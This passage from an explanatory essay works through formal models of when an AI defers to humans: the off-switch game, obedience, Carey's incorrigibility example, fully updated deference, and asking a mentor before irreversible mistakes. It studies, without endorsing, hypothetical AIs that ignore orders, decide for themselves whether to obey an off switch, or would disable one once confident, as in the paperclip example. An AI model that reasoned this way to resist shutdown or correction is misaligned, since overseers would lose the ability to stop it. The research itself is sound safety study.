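E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

and waiting is at least as good as the other two options. It beats acting at once by E[max(−U, 0)], the average harm that the person would prevent. It beats switching off by E[max(U, 0)], the average benefit that the person would let through. The advantage of deferring over the better of the two is therefore

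the smaller of E[max(U, 0)] and E[max(−U, 0)].

The value of deferring is zero if all the candidate rewards agree on the sign of U, even if they disagree about its size, because the ambiguity then doesn't affect the decision. If the river were worth either 0.5 or 1, the agent would not know which, but it would know that the person would choose the river over waiting.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers. An assistant is considering an expensive hotel whose value to its user could be anything from −40 to 60, all equally likely. Booking it without asking returns 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, the user approves 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking returns 18 on average. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the assistant is already 90% sure the user wants the hotel,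 and asking raises the average return only from 40 to 40.5.

Waiting for the person helps only if their decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off with a fixed probability, the expected value of waiting would be a fraction of E[U], which is never better than the better of acting and switching off.

### What deferring is worth for the courier

Here U is the river's value minus 0.4, the value of waiting. Suppose the user can refer the choice to someone who knows the river's value, and doing so lowers the payoff by c. The regret from referring is then c, whatever the river's value. The table shows the largest c at which referring is still worthwhile under each rule.

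| Rule | Choice without referring | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, one option only | River | 0.4 |
| Minimax regret, randomising allowed | River with probability 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Average, all river values weighted equally | River | 0.08 |
| Average, all feasible pairs weighted equally | Wait | 0.072 |
| Maximin | Wait | 0 |

If referring the choice to a human lowers the reward by 0.1, a user who minimises worst-case regret should refer it, but a user who maximises either average should not, because the averages count each possible gain only in proportion to its weight. With equal weight on all feasible pairs, the user would otherwise wait, so the referral helps only if the river is worth more than 0.4. This has a probability of 36%, and the average gain is then 0.2, so the expected gain from referral is 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.072, which is less than 0.1.

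The minimax-regret figure of 0.24 is also an average gain, but under the weights that make the person's knowledge most valuable: 40% on a river value of 1 and 60% on a value of 0. With these weights, the river and waiting both return 0.4 on average, and a person who knows which value is true adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A user with good evidence for other weights would overestimate the value of the person's knowledge by using this figure.

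Referral has no value under maximin. The lowest return from waiting is 0.4, and the lowest return from referring is 0.4 − c, because the person may also choose to wait.

Neth points out that agents averse to ambiguity may even refuse free information. Suppose the river is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and the agent uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule of picking the option with the highest worst-case average. Without advice, it takes the river, which averages 0.5. Someone then offers to tell it whether the river is good, but the agent has no idea how reliable they are. After either answer, the probability that the river is good could be anything from 0 to 1, so the agent would wait and get 0.4. If it foresees this, it will prefer not to hear the answer.

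### Human error

People sometimes approve bad plans and reject good ones. Suppose the person picks the wrong option in 10% of referrals, regardless of the stakes. The worst-case regret of referring the courier's choice then rises from c to c + 0.06, and the average gain over feasible pairs falls from 0.072 to 0.051. If the person is wrong more than 34% of the time, waiting is better on average than referring, even if c = 0.

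When the agent is already confident, asking stops being worthwhile at a much lower error rate. In the second hotel example, asking gained only 0.5. If the assistant mishears 2% of the user's replies, asking returns 39.7, less than the 40 from booking at once, so the assistant should book without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is

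σ² × (average slope of the approval probability) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The slope is how much the chance of approval rises per unit of U. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and the person's approvals closely follow the action's value. The second is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what to do, and the toddler's choices are a poor guide to what is best, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

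A designer could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. In the paper's simulations, however, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced that value, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that learns a person's reward from a series of orders, each of which it may obey or ignore. They prove that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the person's orders are always optimal. When the orders are always optimal, the latest order is the best action under every reward that fits the orders so far, so it is also the best action under the average of those rewards. If the person sometimes errs, a robot that infers the reward can do better than one that always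 obeys. In simulations with 10 actions and 10 reward features, such a robot obeyed less and less as it learned and eventually followed only the orders that were optimal.

### When the true reward is not among the candidates

The case for disobedience depends on the robot having the right candidate rewards. When Milli and colleagues removed some features the person cared about from the robot's model, the robot obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. For instance, a robot that doesn't know its owner minds wet parcels may treat a sensible order to wait out the rain as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

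They also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, computes the reward that best explains that single order. If the model has enough features, the robot's best action under this reward should nearly always be the one the person ordered. If the two often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when no features were missing.

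*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm a wrong model can do. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the robot thinks the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. A robot with this error takes the risky option whatever the person orders, and half the time that option is worth −50. This happens in 5% of all cases and lowers the expected return by 2.5. The other cases cannot make up for this, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

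Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Continuing is better than shutting down under all its candidate rewards, so the robot calculates that it gains nothing from deferring. If the designer hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown commands, the person can order the safe option and shut the robot down if it disobeys, and the expected return is 0.9.

Even this fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes the correctly programmed version shut down too. Compensating it for exactly what it expects to lose works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot worse off, but fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit. Carey chose the sign error for simplicity and notes that a wrong prior could cause the same problems. The example shows that uncertainty about the reward can't replace a working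 off switch, though it doesn't show how likely such errors are.

### Private information on both sides

The person in the off-switch game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

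| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the request. The person's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average return of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the person still approves only on version 2.0, but the average return rises to 1.75. Asking about everything is worse even though the person is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal.

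Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make the decision alone without any loss. When each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the person better information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask if the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but should run one type of code without asking if the person knows the full number. The better information raises the average return from 1 to 4/3, so less deference is not always a bad sign.

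If the assistant can tell the human everything it knows, it can always defer without loss. But when it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can, in some games, change the best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. These results assume a single decision and no penalty for taking up the human's attention.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a cost for asking and another for the person's intervention. In its simplest case, when the AI's own information suggests possible harm, it should ask if

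(probability that the person would intervene) × (harm avoided − cost of intervening) > cost of asking.

Suppose a human's intervention would avoid a harm of 0.4 but lower the reward by 0.1, and asking lowers the reward by 0.02. The AI should then ask when the probability of intervention is above about 7%. It should not ask when its own information indicates that the action is safe, because doing so would lower the reward needlessly and make its requests less useful as warnings.

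### Fully updated deference

An agent that defers because it is uncertain about the reward also has a reason to reduce that uncertainty. *Fully updated deference* raises the objection that the agent could learn what people want by observing them, and would then have no further reason to defer. The formula for the advantage of deferring supports this objection. The advantage shrinks to zero as the agent becomes sure of the sign of U, and becomes negative if the person might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the person's decision as the only source of information. If there were other sources, a robot might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

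If the agent has learned the right reward, this does no harm, because ignoring a mistaken order then benefits the person who gave it. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the agent has learned something false and is sure of it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts a dispute over this objection between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Russell's group at Berkeley. It gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI might let people choose the colour, but it would expect to gain nothing from letting them veto the paperclips, because every reward it considers possible favours paperclips.

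An AI's incentive to ask a person could also come from the rewards it has learned rather than from uncertainty about the person's true reward, as it does in *The Oversight Game* (2025), which extends the off-switch game to many steps. This incentive need not fade as the AI learns more about people, but it is only as good as those learned rewards.

### When the ambiguity never resolves

Partial identification weakens the objection, because an agent that has learned all it can from one kind of data can still have a reason to defer. No matter how long the agent watches the courier choose between the road and the river, it still gains 0.072 on average over the feasible pairs by letting a human choose between the river and waiting.

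That reason to defer applies only when the person knows something the agent cannot infer. The courier knows what the river is worth, but a dispatcher who has seen only the same delivery records as the agent does not. By Garber and colleagues' result, the agent loses nothing by deciding without the dispatcher.

It also depends on the agent's initial weights, which the courier's behaviour cannot correct. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the river is worth 1 and thinks it is otherwise worth 0. Deferring then gains only 0.004 on average, and if the person errs in more than about 0.7% of referrals, the agent expects to do better by taking the river without asking. An agent that minimises worst-case regret uses no weights, so it would still defer to a reliable person even if each referral reduced its reward by up to 0.24. It would stop deferring only if its feasible set wrongly excluded the low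 river values.

Each referral also provides a new kind of data. If a reliable person rejects the river once, the agent learns that the river is worth no more than 0.4 and can wait on later days without asking. This makes the first referral more valuable, because an answer that guides 1,000 deliveries gains 72 on average, compared with 0.072 for a single delivery. But deferring about the same choice soon has no value. If waiting later becomes worth only 0.2, the remaining candidates disagree again and the agent has a new reason to ask. The agent therefore keeps deferring only while new choices arise that earlier answers did not settle.

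### Asking for help before irreversible mistakes

An agent can also decide when to ask without using a reward. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a long series of situations in which a single mistake may be irreparable. At each step it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent never observes how risky its actions are. Its regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole series minus the agent's.

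They first prove that, in general, the agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or do terribly in the worst case. If the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't learn anything about one region from advice about another. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but the risks accumulate. With a 1% risk of catastrophe at every step, the agent has only a 0.004% chance of avoiding one for 1,000 steps.

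The agent can do much better under two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, and an action the mentor takes in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent then learns to predict the mentor's actions. It takes the predicted action if the mentor has taken that action in a similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. As the number of steps grows, both its total regret and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero.

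*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn a high reward, in environments where some actions have permanent effects. Without help, an agent might face two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no way to tell them apart. If the agent can ask a mentor for help, its average loss per step relative to the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

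However, requests can take an extremely long time to become rare. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Plaut and colleagues' bound on the share of steps with a request is T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. After a million steps, the bound is about 3% with one dimension and 53% with ten. With ten dimensions, it would take about 10³³ steps to fall to 3%. They suggest that starting with recorded demonstrations could improve these bounds considerably, and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

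This kind of agent asks because a situation is unfamiliar, whether or not the candidate rewards disagree about it. When the road closes, it would ask about the river even if every candidate ranked the river above waiting. That wastes some of the mentor's time, but it also protects against errors like Carey's, where all the candidates agree but are wrong. The protection depends on how good the mentor is, because the agent copies the mentor's mistakes, and on whether the agent recognises unfamiliar situations. The proofs assume that it can measure perfectly how similar two situations are, but doing this reliably is still a major open problem.
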